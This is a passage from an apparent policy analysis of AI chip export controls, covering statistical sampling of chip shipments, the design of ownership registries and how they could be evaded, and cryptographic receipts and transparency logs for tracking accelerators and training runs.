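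The formula becomes inaccurate for small batches, because the laboratory doesn't put a chip back after testing it. Take a server with eight accelerators, one of them misdescribed. If the laboratory tests all eight, it is certain to find the bad one, but the formula gives 1 − (7/8)^8, or only 66%. Each time the laboratory removes a good chip, the bad one becomes a larger share of what is left. For a batch of *N* chips of which *D* are misdescribed, the exact chance is:

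P = 1 − [(*N* − *D*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Each bracketed term is the chance that the next chip is as described, given that all the earlier ones were. If exactly one of eight chips is bad, testing four gives a 50% chance of finding it, and testing all eight gives 100%.

A realistic example is 10,000 chips, about the number that ByteDance and Tencent each received. If 100 of them are misdescribed, the laboratory needs to test about 294 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, slightly fewer than the simple formula gives. If only 10 are misdescribed, it needs to test about 2,590, compared with 2,995 by the simple formula. Testing 2,590 chips leaves about 74% untested, so the chance of missing all ten misdescribed chips is roughly 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5%.

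If a shipment contains 100 or more misdescribed chips, 294 tests will find at least one of them at least 95% of the time. If it contains only ten, the same number of tests will find one about 26% of the time. Finding nothing in 294 tests therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that every chip in the shipment is as described.

That is probably good enough for export control, because ten faster chips would make very little difference to China's computing power. BIS's threshold for remote access, 12 million units of TPP, gives an idea of how much computing it worries about. About 330 B200s would reach it. If someone hid 330 B200s in a shipment of 10,000 chips, a laboratory would need to test only 89 chips for a 95% chance of finding one.

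The formula assumes that the laboratory picks chips at random from the whole shipment. If the exporter chooses which chips to bring, the results can't be extended to the rest. Testing whole servers also weakens the sample. Accelerators often travel eight to a server, and it is convenient to test all eight at once. Suppose that 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, and that 12 of those servers contain only misdescribed chips, 96 in total. Testing every chip in 37 servers takes 296 tests but involves only 37 random draws, so the laboratory has about a 30% chance of picking at least one of the 12 bad servers. Testing one chip in each of 294 servers would take about as many tests and give a much better chance of finding a misdescribed chip.

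### When the test itself can miss a fault

So far the calculation has assumed that the laboratory recognises every misdescribed chip it tests. Suppose instead that it recognises one with probability *s*. For each chip it picks, the chance of finding a fault is now the chance that the chip is misdescribed multiplied by the chance that the test shows it, or *s* × *f*. The formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*n*

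If a test catches half of all faults, the laboratory therefore has to test about twice as many chips. The table gives the approximate number of chips to test for a 95% chance of finding at least one misdescribed chip in a shipment of 10,000, corrected for sampling without replacement.

| Misdescribed chips | Tests needed if the test never misses | Tests needed if it catches four in five |
|---|---|---|
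| 330 | 89 | 112 |
| 100 | 294 | 370 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 3,240 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible: testing every chip gives 80% |

The extended formula also assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing one misdescribed chip does not make the test more likely to miss the next. This is reasonable when misses come from a careless technician or a noisy instrument, but not when they come from deliberate deception. If firmware slows every fast chip to the speed of an H200 during a speed test, the test will miss all of them, so *s* and P are both zero however many chips the laboratory tests. Against a dishonest exporter, it would be better to spend the money on taking ten chips apart than on running the same speed test on another thousand.

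Tests can also fail good chips. If a test fails one good chip in a thousand, a laboratory that tests 294 chips from an honest shipment has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. The laboratory therefore needs a procedure for retesting chips that fail, preferably one that the exporter can't use to hide real failures.

### Where the chip goes afterwards

Even a perfect test of every chip would not show whether a shipment will be diverted. An H200 on its way to Tencent gives the same measurements as one on its way to a military laboratory, so an official who thought there was a 10% chance that a shipment would end up with a forbidden user should still think so after the chips pass. The accelerators in the smuggling cases were valuable because they were genuine, and they would presumably have passed too.

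The H200 rule covers the destination separately, through paperwork. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, list certain customers who will use them remotely, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. Later reporting supports them. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a New York Times investigation in which reporters visited the addresses of two approved H200 buyers and found empty offices. Receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies, whose executives often had links to firms under United States sanctions for supplying the Chinese military.

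BIS background checks are the main protection against such buyers, and they may have been hasty. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

Even an honest buyer may put the chips somewhere unexpected. According to Tom's Hardware, ByteDance and Tencent have licences for up to 100,000 H200s each, and the Chinese government wants most of them kept in Hong Kong, off the mainland. A laboratory certificate would be the same wherever the chips were kept. To know where they are a year later, BIS would need a record that someone updates whenever the chips move.

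## Designing the chip registry

As of December 2026, no United States law requires such a record. BIS can use licence applications and export filings to add up what exporters have shipped to a customer, but Avellar points out that these totals do not show what the customer still has. The general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved in advance, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. The Chip Security Act, still a bill, could extend inventory monitoring to other chips abroad.

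Researchers have proposed several broader registries, which vary largely because their purposes differ. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners so that inspectors could pick chips at random and check whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) described an international ledger of transfers that would show governments how much computing power each owner has. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, proposed a United States registry in 2024, with better export enforcement as one of its main aims. In 2025, CNAS proposed a narrower duty to notify BIS when chips change hands or move.

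Two other proposals are much more ambitious. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to be able to pause the largest training runs worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require governments to declare the chips already in their countries.

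| Proposal | Who keeps the registry | Chips covered | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Data-centre AI chips, possibly exempting individual buyers | Each holder, from the foundry to the final owner | Production, handovers, resale, damage |
| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | New chips for AI supercomputers | Makers, sellers and resellers | Transfers |
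| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | Chip vendors first, then anyone who transfers chips | Manufacture, transfers |
| CNAS | BIS | More than 100 controlled items in three months, if a foreign place or party is involved | The owner before the transfer | Sales, moves, losses |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international technical body | Chips above a performance benchmark | Makers and foundries, then holders | Production, sales, transfers, declared use |
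| MIRI draft | The treaty's technical body | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and newly made AI chips | Governments | Existing stock, production, transfers, destruction |

### Which chips to register

A registry can cover every chip above a certain performance, or only chips held in large numbers. The first option is simpler, because a chip's performance doesn't change when someone sells it. Registering these chips at the factory is also inexpensive. Convergence Analysis found that only two or three American vendors would have to comply at first, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers rented out computing time on their own chips instead of selling them. A registry that began with the first sale would miss those chips, so it is better to register chips when they are made.

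CNAS would require reports only from those who transfer more than 100 items in three months under 4A090, the export category for computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips. One item can be a whole server with eight accelerators, so a shell company could pass on 400 servers a year, or 3,200 accelerators, without having to report. About 44 such companies could handle all 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated smugglers had taken to China in 2024. Their suppliers would probably exceed the threshold and have to report, so the registry would at least show the chips reaching the shell companies.

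Sastry and colleagues mention a tax rule that requires American businesses to report cash payments above $10,000 and counts related transactions together. A chip registry could likewise add up the transfers of all companies under the same control, although BIS would first have to find out who controlled each company.

The MIRI draft sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the threshold by accident. That many chips would need about two years to reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit. The draft does not require the registration of smaller sets, partly on the expectation that few loose chips will remain once the clusters are on record. But a chip can move in and out of the registry as its owner rearranges machines. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters to avoid registration,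 though an inspector would have to show that this was the owner's reason.

It seems better to combine the two approaches by registering every data-centre accelerator at the factory and applying a quantity threshold only to later reports. The registry could exclude gaming cards, as Shavit intended.

### What each entry holds

The draft rule from CNAS is the most specific about what to record. For each item, the owner would give:

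- the serial number, product name and export category
- whether the item is lost
- the new owner's name, address and telephone number
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the new location
- the expected start and completion dates of the transfer.

Listing the owner and the location separately is useful because many AI companies keep their chips in somebody else's building.

The rule defines the serial number as the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device. For a complete server, this may well be the number on the case. The owner could then remove eight accelerators, sell them and leave the registered server in its rack. To prevent this, the registry would have to link each server's number to the chips inside, and preferably to the public keys they use for attestation. It would also have to record repairs, since technicians move chips between servers.

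The MIRI draft adds the connections between chips, which determine whether the chips can work together on a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also record what each holder says the chips are for. This field is probably not worth including in an export registry, because a cloud company's customers may change daily and the entry would soon be out of date. It is also the information that companies would most want to keep secret.

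The registry should keep old entries when new ones are added. If it showed only the current owner, an investigator could not trace a chip found in Shenzhen back through the companies that had sold it. Corrections should also be new entries, and signed receipts could help outsiders detect later alterations.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose keeping two databases that can be checked against each other, one recording how many chips factories produce and sell and the other recording individual chips and their holders. If the factories reported 100,000 chips and the second database contained only 97,000, someone would have to account for the other 3,000.

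### Who reports, and whether they can be made to

Chipmakers are the easiest to regulate, but they often know only the first buyer. According to Avellar, many of Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors to a much larger number of small resellers. CNAS thinks most smuggling happens after the distributors have sold the chips. If only chipmakers reported, the registry would lose track of chips just before most of the smuggling happens.

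CNAS therefore puts the duty to report on whoever owned the chips before the transfer. Suppose a distributor sells 800 chips to a reseller and reports the sale. The reseller then sells them to a smuggler without reporting it. The registry still lists the reseller as the owner, so the reseller must produce the chips or explain their absence when BIS asks. Shavit likewise makes the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing between the foundry and the final owner.

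This fails if the reseller was a shell company that has since closed. Requiring the buyer to confirm each sale would expose a seller who had falsely named a real company as the buyer, but a shell company set up by the smuggler would confirm the sale. The chip's holder also has to report some things that no seller can know, such as the chip failing or moving to another building.

Many of these transfers are between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found precedents for making American organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for requiring such reports from two foreign organisations. It concluded that a worldwide reporting duty would need a drastic expansion of the American rules on foreign-made products, and that allies would probably object to the surveillance. CNAS, however, believes BIS could act under its existing powers, and it based its text on a reporting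 rule for thermal imaging cameras.

CNAS seems to have the better legal case, because foreign resellers of controlled chips are already liable under United States export rules, but getting them to comply would be harder. According to Avellar, tracking chips through a foreign company would require access to its records and perhaps its premises, which may be impractical without an agreement with its government. BIS could still blacklist a company that failed to report, and Nvidia could stop supplying it. These penalties would matter much more to an established distributor than to a company created for a single order.

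In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a more cooperative approach, in which allied governments agree on the controls and can withhold advanced chips from countries that become unregulated havens. This arrangement would include an audited registry, and governments that had helped to design it would presumably be more willing to let auditors inspect their companies' records.

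### How quickly

The CNAS draft requires a report by the end of the month after the transfer, so a company that sold chips on 1 March would have until 30 April. CNAS found that smuggled chips took weeks rather than months to reach China in 2024, so they could arrive before BIS received the first report. Such a registry would help investigators find out what had happened but would rarely help anyone stop a shipment.

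The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before a transfer, and lets inspectors watch it. Approval would be the norm for transfers within and between member countries. Emergency moves could go ahead without notice. The notice period gives officials time to intervene, but it would make an American company wait two weeks to move servers from Ohio to Texas.

For export controls, it would make sense to require advance notice only when chips cross a border. Exporters already file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and BIS could ask for serial numbers in that filing. But chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia do not pass through this system, so they would need a separate notice.

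The registry needs a rule for broken chips, because an owner who has sold a chip could claim that it broke. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and owners may not salvage parts without permission. That is reasonable for a treaty, but an export registry could probably accept the manufacturer's record of receiving the failed chip back.

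Faster reports are useful only if BIS has the staff to act on them. CNAS counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. If following up one discrepancy took an officer a week, six officers doing nothing else could deal with about 300 a year. CNAS says that its proposal needs no increase in BIS's budget. This is plausible for collecting the reports, which companies would email as spreadsheets, but not for acting on them.

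CNAS put BIS's total budget at $191 million in 2025, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar expects even this would not fully close the gap. BIS would therefore have to choose which discrepancies to pursue, perhaps beginning with large ones in the countries that smugglers use most.

### Who may read it

Cloud companies often keep the locations and capacity of their large data centres secret, and Sastry and colleagues warn that storing such information centrally would attract spies. Competitors could use a stolen registry to learn how large a model a company could train, and thieves could use it to find the warehouse holding a new delivery. Sastry and colleagues also point out that an official who moved to a competing company could take sensitive knowledge along.

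Under a treaty, the registry would give each government a list of the other side's most important computing sites. The MIRI draft treats this partly as an advantage, because governments could more easily disable chips in known places if a country broke the agreement. But a government that feared an attack might be tempted to leave some sites off the list. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing such information without publishing it when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement attached to the 1991 START I treaty.

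For a United States registry, the obvious model is the system for export filings. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see the filings, but the public can't. Avellar suggests a secure platform to give accredited auditors the relevant parts. A chip registry could restrict access further:

- An inspector would see the entries for one site, shortly before a visit.
- A customs officer or prospective buyer could enter a serial number and learn only whether the chip was registered and whether anyone had reported it missing.
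- Congress and outside researchers would receive totals by country and type of chip.

Only a few officials would need to search the whole registry. Restricting everyone else's access would protect trade secrets from ordinary users but not from someone who broke into the database. Storing serial numbers in one system and names and addresses in another would make a single theft less damaging, and an outside body could hold one of the two systems.

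Sastry and colleagues also ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a registry. Leaving out consumer hardware removes most of the risk to private individuals, but it gives less protection to a small AI company whose government wants to know exactly which chips the company owns.

### Chips sold before the registry opens

Chips already in use are the hardest to register. In 2023 Shavit put their number in the hundreds of thousands and warned that governments might be unable to find many of them. The problem has grown since then. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is 466,000.

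The CNAS rule would apply only to transfers after a chosen date, so a chip that stayed in its rack with the same owner would never enter the registry. The MIRI draft instead gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a list. Governments must then update the list at least every 90 days.

According to the draft, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption, and intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. The draft describes detection as uncertain for sites of 1,000 and likely to be very difficult below 100. The duty to register begins at 16, so for the smaller clusters a government would depend on owners' honesty, distributors' sales records, tips from whistleblowers and interviews with people who build data centres.

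Sales records are probably the best place to start. Chip makers know how many accelerators they sold to each direct customer. Officials could ask each customer which chips it still has, which it has scrapped and who bought the rest, then ask those buyers the same questions. They couldn't trace chips past companies that had closed or lost their records, but they would have a list of chips to look for.

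Owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to register them, since doing so would amount to a confession. An amnesty might persuade some of them, but it would also reward the smuggling. It would do little in China, where most of the owners are beyond BIS's reach.

The MIRI draft also discusses registering chips in stages. Governments might have ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Intelligence services could check the declarations in the same order, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them. The registry could also require stronger evidence at each stage. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, recommended that BIS create a registry of large collections of chips and plan for increasingly direct verification, including security features on the chips. For older chips without attestation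 keys, the registry would have to keep relying on paper records.

Unregistered chips limit what any later check can establish. Shavit notes that inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on them. Unregistered chips can also make a registered cluster more powerful than it looks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning as a strong defence against secret AI development, but warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware. If a company trained a model on 8,000 registered chips and added unregistered ones with the combined speed of another 2,000, the run could use 25% more computing power than the registry suggested.

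Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones get faster. Waiting for that to happen is acceptable for an export registry, which would still record each new generation. It would not work for a treaty in its first few years, when the old chips would be a large share of the total.

### Checking the registry against a count

Once an owner has made an opening declaration, inspectors can work out how many chips it should have later by adding the chips that arrived and subtracting those that left or went out of service. Suppose a cloud company's entries for one year are as follows.

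| | Chips |
|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 50,000 |
| Received | + 12,000 |
| Transferred to others | − 8,000 |
| Retired | − 1,500 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 52,500 |
| Counted by inspectors | 51,900 |
| Missing | 600 |

Without a registry, BIS might know only that exporters had shipped 62,000 chips to the company over the years. Its records would show 10,100 more chips than the count, and BIS could not easily tell that 9,500 of them had left or gone out of service. Megaspeed's 50,000 or so missing processors present the same difficulty on a larger scale, because there is no public record of transfers that might explain the gap.

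The missing 600 chips, or 1.1% of the expected total, could have several explanations.

- They may be in transit. Six hundred chips fill 75 servers, which could be a single delivery that the company recorded on dispatch and had not yet received. Shipping papers would settle this within days.
- They may have failed. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the company would lose about 230 chips a year, so unreported failures could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The rate is uncertain, because it amounts to only about five replacements a year in the fleet that the researchers studied.
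- The opening figure may have been wrong. If the company had only 49,400 chips at the start, none has gone missing.
- Someone may have sold them. At the MIRI draft's price for H100s, they would be worth about $19 million.

The pattern of missing chips helps to identify why they are missing. If 75 complete servers are missing from one building, a delayed delivery or a sale is more likely than a series of failures. Single chips missing from hundreds of servers would suggest poor repair records.

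Inspectors should also look closely at the 1,500 retired chips. They are 3% of the opening stock, which is more than six times the failure rate in the study. The company may have replaced some old machines, but the expected total would be the same if it had sold 1,000 working chips and recorded them as retired. Inspectors could tell the two cases apart only from returned chips or evidence of destruction.

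How much the 600 chips matter depends on the registry's purpose. They equal about 0.1% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken to China, so BIS might reasonably give priority to larger cases. A treaty inspector would be far more worried, because on the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed and efficiency, 600 H100s could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

Inspectors would learn more by matching serial numbers than by comparing totals. Suppose a company has registered 52,500 chips and inspectors find 51,900. Comparing totals would reveal only a shortfall of 600. By matching serial numbers, inspectors might find that 800 registered chips are missing and that 200 of the chips present were never declared. If the company had brought in another 600 undeclared chips before the inspection, the totals would have matched.

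BIS could also check some of the registered chips without travelling. Avellar proposes picking serial numbers at random from the registry and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Officials would have to test each chip as well as read its label.

BIS would need to request about 260 chips to have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of the 600 that are missing. That would more than double the roughly 230 replacements that this company would otherwise make in a year. Avellar expects such requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make, which would be true of a few dozen requests but not of 260. BIS could reduce the burden by asking for a signed attestation from most of the selected chips and having only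 a few sent in.

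## Receipts that let others check the registry

Matching chips against the registry works only if nobody has tampered with the entries that owners made. A corrupt official or an intruder could delete a transfer, change a buyer's name or backdate a late report. Such changes may leave no trace in an ordinary database or a folder of emailed spreadsheets. A receipt is a signed proof that a particular entry was in the registry at a particular time. If enough outsiders hold receipts, they can prove that someone has changed the registry.

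### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which most of these systems use, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has kept the hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed, even without a copy of the original.

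A digital signature shows who made a statement. It uses the same kind of key pair as an attestation, but a company rather than a chip holds the private key. The company signs the hash of its statement, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The company can't plausibly deny making the statement later unless it claims that someone stole its key.

### Building a receipt

Suppose a cloud company wants to register a new server.

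1. The company writes a statement with the chips' identifiers, its own name and the server's location, and signs it.
2. The registry checks the signature against its list of known companies. It also checks that the statement follows the rules, for example by identifying every chip.
3. The registry adds the statement to the end of its log and updates a hash tree that covers the whole log.
4. The registry signs the hash at the top of the tree, called the root. It sends the company this signature and a proof of inclusion, which is the short list of other hashes that connect the company's entry to the root.

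To build the tree (also called a Merkle tree), the registry hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash is left. In a log of eight entries, call the hashes of the entries h1 to h8. If the company's statement is the third entry, the calculation from its entry to the root is:

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

The company can work out h3 from its own statement, so it needs only h4, h12 and h5678 from the registry. If an official later changes the third entry, h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change. The company can then use its receipt to prove that the altered log no longer matches the root the registry signed.

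Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and a log of 100 million needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Other designs need somewhat more. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier system by Crosby and Wallach that needed 3 kilobytes for 80 million events. With proofs of either size, a customs officer could check a receipt on a phone without a connection to the registry.

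To check a receipt, the officer's software calculates the root from the statement and the proof, then checks the registry's signature on that root. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, recommend leaving the root out of the receipt. The software then has to calculate the root itself, so it can't mistakenly accept a valid signature on an unrelated one.

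Each receipt gives the entry's position and the size of the log at the time, which Steele and colleagues identify as a privacy risk. A competitor that bought one chip in January and another in February could compare the receipts to see how many entries the registry had added in between, and estimate the month's sales.

The registry can keep the statements private by putting only their hashes in the log. But serial numbers follow patterns, so someone could hash every likely statement until one matched. The registry can prevent this by adding a long random number to each statement before hashing it.

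### Why outsiders must compare copies

A receipt protects an entry only if somebody keeps the receipt and presents it. If an official deletes the entries of a shell company that closed last year, probably nobody will complain. Outsiders therefore also need a way to check that the registry has kept all its old entries, including those of other companies.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with exactly the same entries, in the same order, as an older one. Suppose an outsider saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the registry sends the new root and h5678, and the outsider checks that H(h1234, h5678) gives the new root. If anyone had changed, removed or reordered the first four entries, the check would fail. Other sizes take a few more hashes. An example by Steele and colleagues, in which a log grows from 20 entries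 to 104, takes six.

The same check limits backdating. Suppose a reseller missed a 30 April deadline and bribes an official in June to add a report dated 15 April. The official can give the entry any date but must add it to the end of the log, because inserting it earlier would change roots that outsiders have already saved. If outsiders save a root every day, the official can backdate a registration by at most a day.

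The registry could still cheat by keeping two logs, showing the buyer one that includes a transfer and BIS one that omits it. The registry only adds entries to each log, so each passes its own consistency checks. The fraud can be detected only by comparing the roots that BIS and the buyer received.

Organisations called witnesses can do this comparison routinely. The registry sends each witness its latest root, along with a consistency proof linking it to the root that the witness last signed. The witness signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Suppose there are five witnesses and a receipt is valid only with the signatures of four. Two conflicting logs would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Witnesses don't need to see serial numbers or company names, which would make it easier for a foreign government or a competing chipmaker to serve as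 one.

A hash tree is much less useful without witnesses or some other outside comparison. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a log of decisions by AI systems, acknowledges that its design has no such comparison and calls the result local evidence. An inspector with such a log would still have to trust whoever runs it.

### Certificate Transparency

Websites have used this method for years. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate from a certificate authority, which is supposed to check that the applicant controls the site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, in which several independent organisations keep public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least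 two logs have accepted it.

The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner find out. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes one such case, in which the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for the address of a Cloudflare service used by millions of devices. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

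The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare runs such logs and offers its customers a service that watches them. Its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were so many. Finding the certificates in the logs also took some luck, because most software that connects to this service doesn't require proof of logging, so Fina could have left them out without causing an obvious problem.

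Too many alerts would also be a problem for a chip registry. Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes how Cloudflare's service, which covers more than 650,000 customer domains, sent customers alerts about certificates that Cloudflare had issued for them. A chip registry would similarly record many routine repairs and moves, and would need to filter them out before anyone could spot a suspicious transfer.

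The bigger difference is that a website's owner wants to find false certificates, because they help impostors, whereas a smuggler's shell company has no such reason to report a false entry. BIS or somebody it pays would therefore have to watch the log.

Certificate Transparency depends on browsers to enforce it. Customs officers, buyers and repair centres could enforce a chip registry by refusing any chip without a receipt. Strict enforcement also penalises honest mistakes. alt-c's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that 16 authorities mishandled a routine change of logs that December and issued certificates that browsers rejected. A similar mistake in a chip registry could delay a shipment or leave a new cluster idle, so the registry would need a quick way to correct it.

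### The current standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has extended this approach from website certificates to supply chains in a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, is the project's main document. It appeared in June 2026, as did the standard for the receipts, which use a compact format for signed data called COSE. Both are Proposed Standards, the first level of the IETF's standards track.

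Some of the software rules were still unpublished that summer. In July, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a list of the group's documents, showed that a standard way to submit statements and collect receipts was with the editors awaiting publication. No law requires chip owners to use any of this.

SCITT has three features that would suit a chip registry. It requires the registry to record its own rules and its list of accepted signers in the log, so an official can't quietly relax a rule for one company. It also requires the registry to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks on every entry. Finally, a company can register the same statement in several logs, so a treaty could require receipts from both an American and a Chinese registry, and neither government would have to trust the other's registry.

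Birkholz and colleagues concentrate on software but note that the same method works for hardware. *Applying SCITT to Hardware, IoT Device, and Cloud Compute Resource Supply Chains* (Aoki, 2026) describes how this might work, with signed statements for a device's manufacture, repair, change of owner and disposal. It is one person's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed. Aoki does not want the SCITT group to write rules for hardware, so somebody else would have to decide what a statement about a chip must contain and who may sign it. BIS would be the obvious choice for exported accelerators.

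### A transfer that both sides sign

Each SCITT statement has a single signer, so recording a sale takes one statement from the seller and another from the buyer. The buyer's signature is useful because the buyer may have different reasons to lie than the seller. *Notarized Agents* (2026) uses a similar idea to record what AI agents do online. The service that receives an agent's request signs the record, because the agent's operator might want to misrepresent what the agent did.

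Suppose that reseller A sells a chip to company B on 3 March.

1. A signs a statement that it is transferring the chip to B. The statement identifies the chip by its attestation key and includes the hash of the entry that made A the owner.
2. B takes delivery and asks the chip for an attestation, to confirm that it has the right key. B then signs an acceptance that includes the hash of A's statement.
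3. The registry checks both signatures and confirms that A is the current owner. It adds the two statements to the log and sends A and B their receipts. Until B accepts the chip, A remains responsible for it.

On 10 March, A tries to sell the same chip to company C. A still has the genuine receipt from when it bought the chip. The receipt proves that the purchase is in the log, but not that it is the latest entry for the chip. C should therefore insist on a new receipt before paying. The registry's records list B as the owner, so an honest registry will refuse to record the second sale.

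If a corrupt official records the second sale anyway, the log will contain two statements signed by A, each transferring the chip from the same earlier entry to a different buyer. Anyone with access to both can prove that A sold the chip twice. An auditor who repeats the registry's checks can also prove that the registry should have rejected the second sale.

The registry might instead hide B's entry when C asks about the chip. Inclusion and consistency proofs don't prevent this, because they can't show that a search has returned every relevant entry. *Notarized Agents* also treats this as a separate problem. One solution is a second hash tree, arranged by chip identifier, with one place for each chip that records its current owner. The registry could then prove to C who owned the chip, using about 20 more hashes for a million chips. The standard by Steele and colleagues allows other kinds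 of tree, but the one it defines supports only inclusion and consistency proofs, so a chip registry would need to extend the standard.

### What a receipt can't prove

A smuggler would be unlikely to register both sales, because it would be simpler to have a shell company sign as the buyer and then send the chip to China. If the smuggler switched the chip on before shipping it, even the attestation would be genuine, and every receipt would pass every check.

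A receipt proves that someone made a claim and that the registry recorded it, not that the claim was true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that companies can register false statements, by accident or on purpose, and can choose not to register others. Lenders have had the same problem with warehouse receipts for goods that were not in the warehouse. Aoki thinks the main risk of using SCITT for hardware is that people will read too much into a valid receipt. For example, an official might accept an old attestation as evidence of a chip's present condition, or mistake a statement about a product model for one about a particular device.

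A signed statement helps investigators even if it is false. If inspectors find 800 chips missing, the company can't claim that the registry invented or altered the company's signed report that they were there in June. That may deter an established distributor from lying, though probably not a shell company.

### Signed records of training runs

Researchers have proposed similar records for training runs, which could link a finished model to the chips, code and data that produced it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) described a working example called AICert. It uses a security chip that most servers already have on their main circuit board. The chip records hashes of the server's software as it starts up, then of the training code, the data and the finished model, and signs the result. Any later change to the model would change its hash. AICert worked only for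 fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and no independent party had audited it.

A signed record is reliable only if the signing key is secure. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a developer's training job and signs a record of the job's inputs and outputs. The prototype signs every record with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could sign a false record for any model.

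Most of these records contain little information about which chips did the work. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose recording the type of accelerator and the start and end times, and having companies quarantine or block any model without enough evidence. They had not yet tested the idea. Finding the chips in a registry would also require their individual identifiers, not just the type of accelerator.

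In the most thorough test so far, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) built a system that signs a record of every update to a model during training. Its "witness" is this record, not an organisation that compares logs. Each entry contains hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they give the recorded result. If a developer falsified 299 updates, the system would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them, by the same formula as for laboratory samples.

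On models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long. That slowdown is small enough to be practical, but the largest models are far bigger. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate it. This assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which they built the system for, but it would be a poor one for a government trying to evade a treaty. A cryptographic proof could replace the disguised program, but it would be slower.

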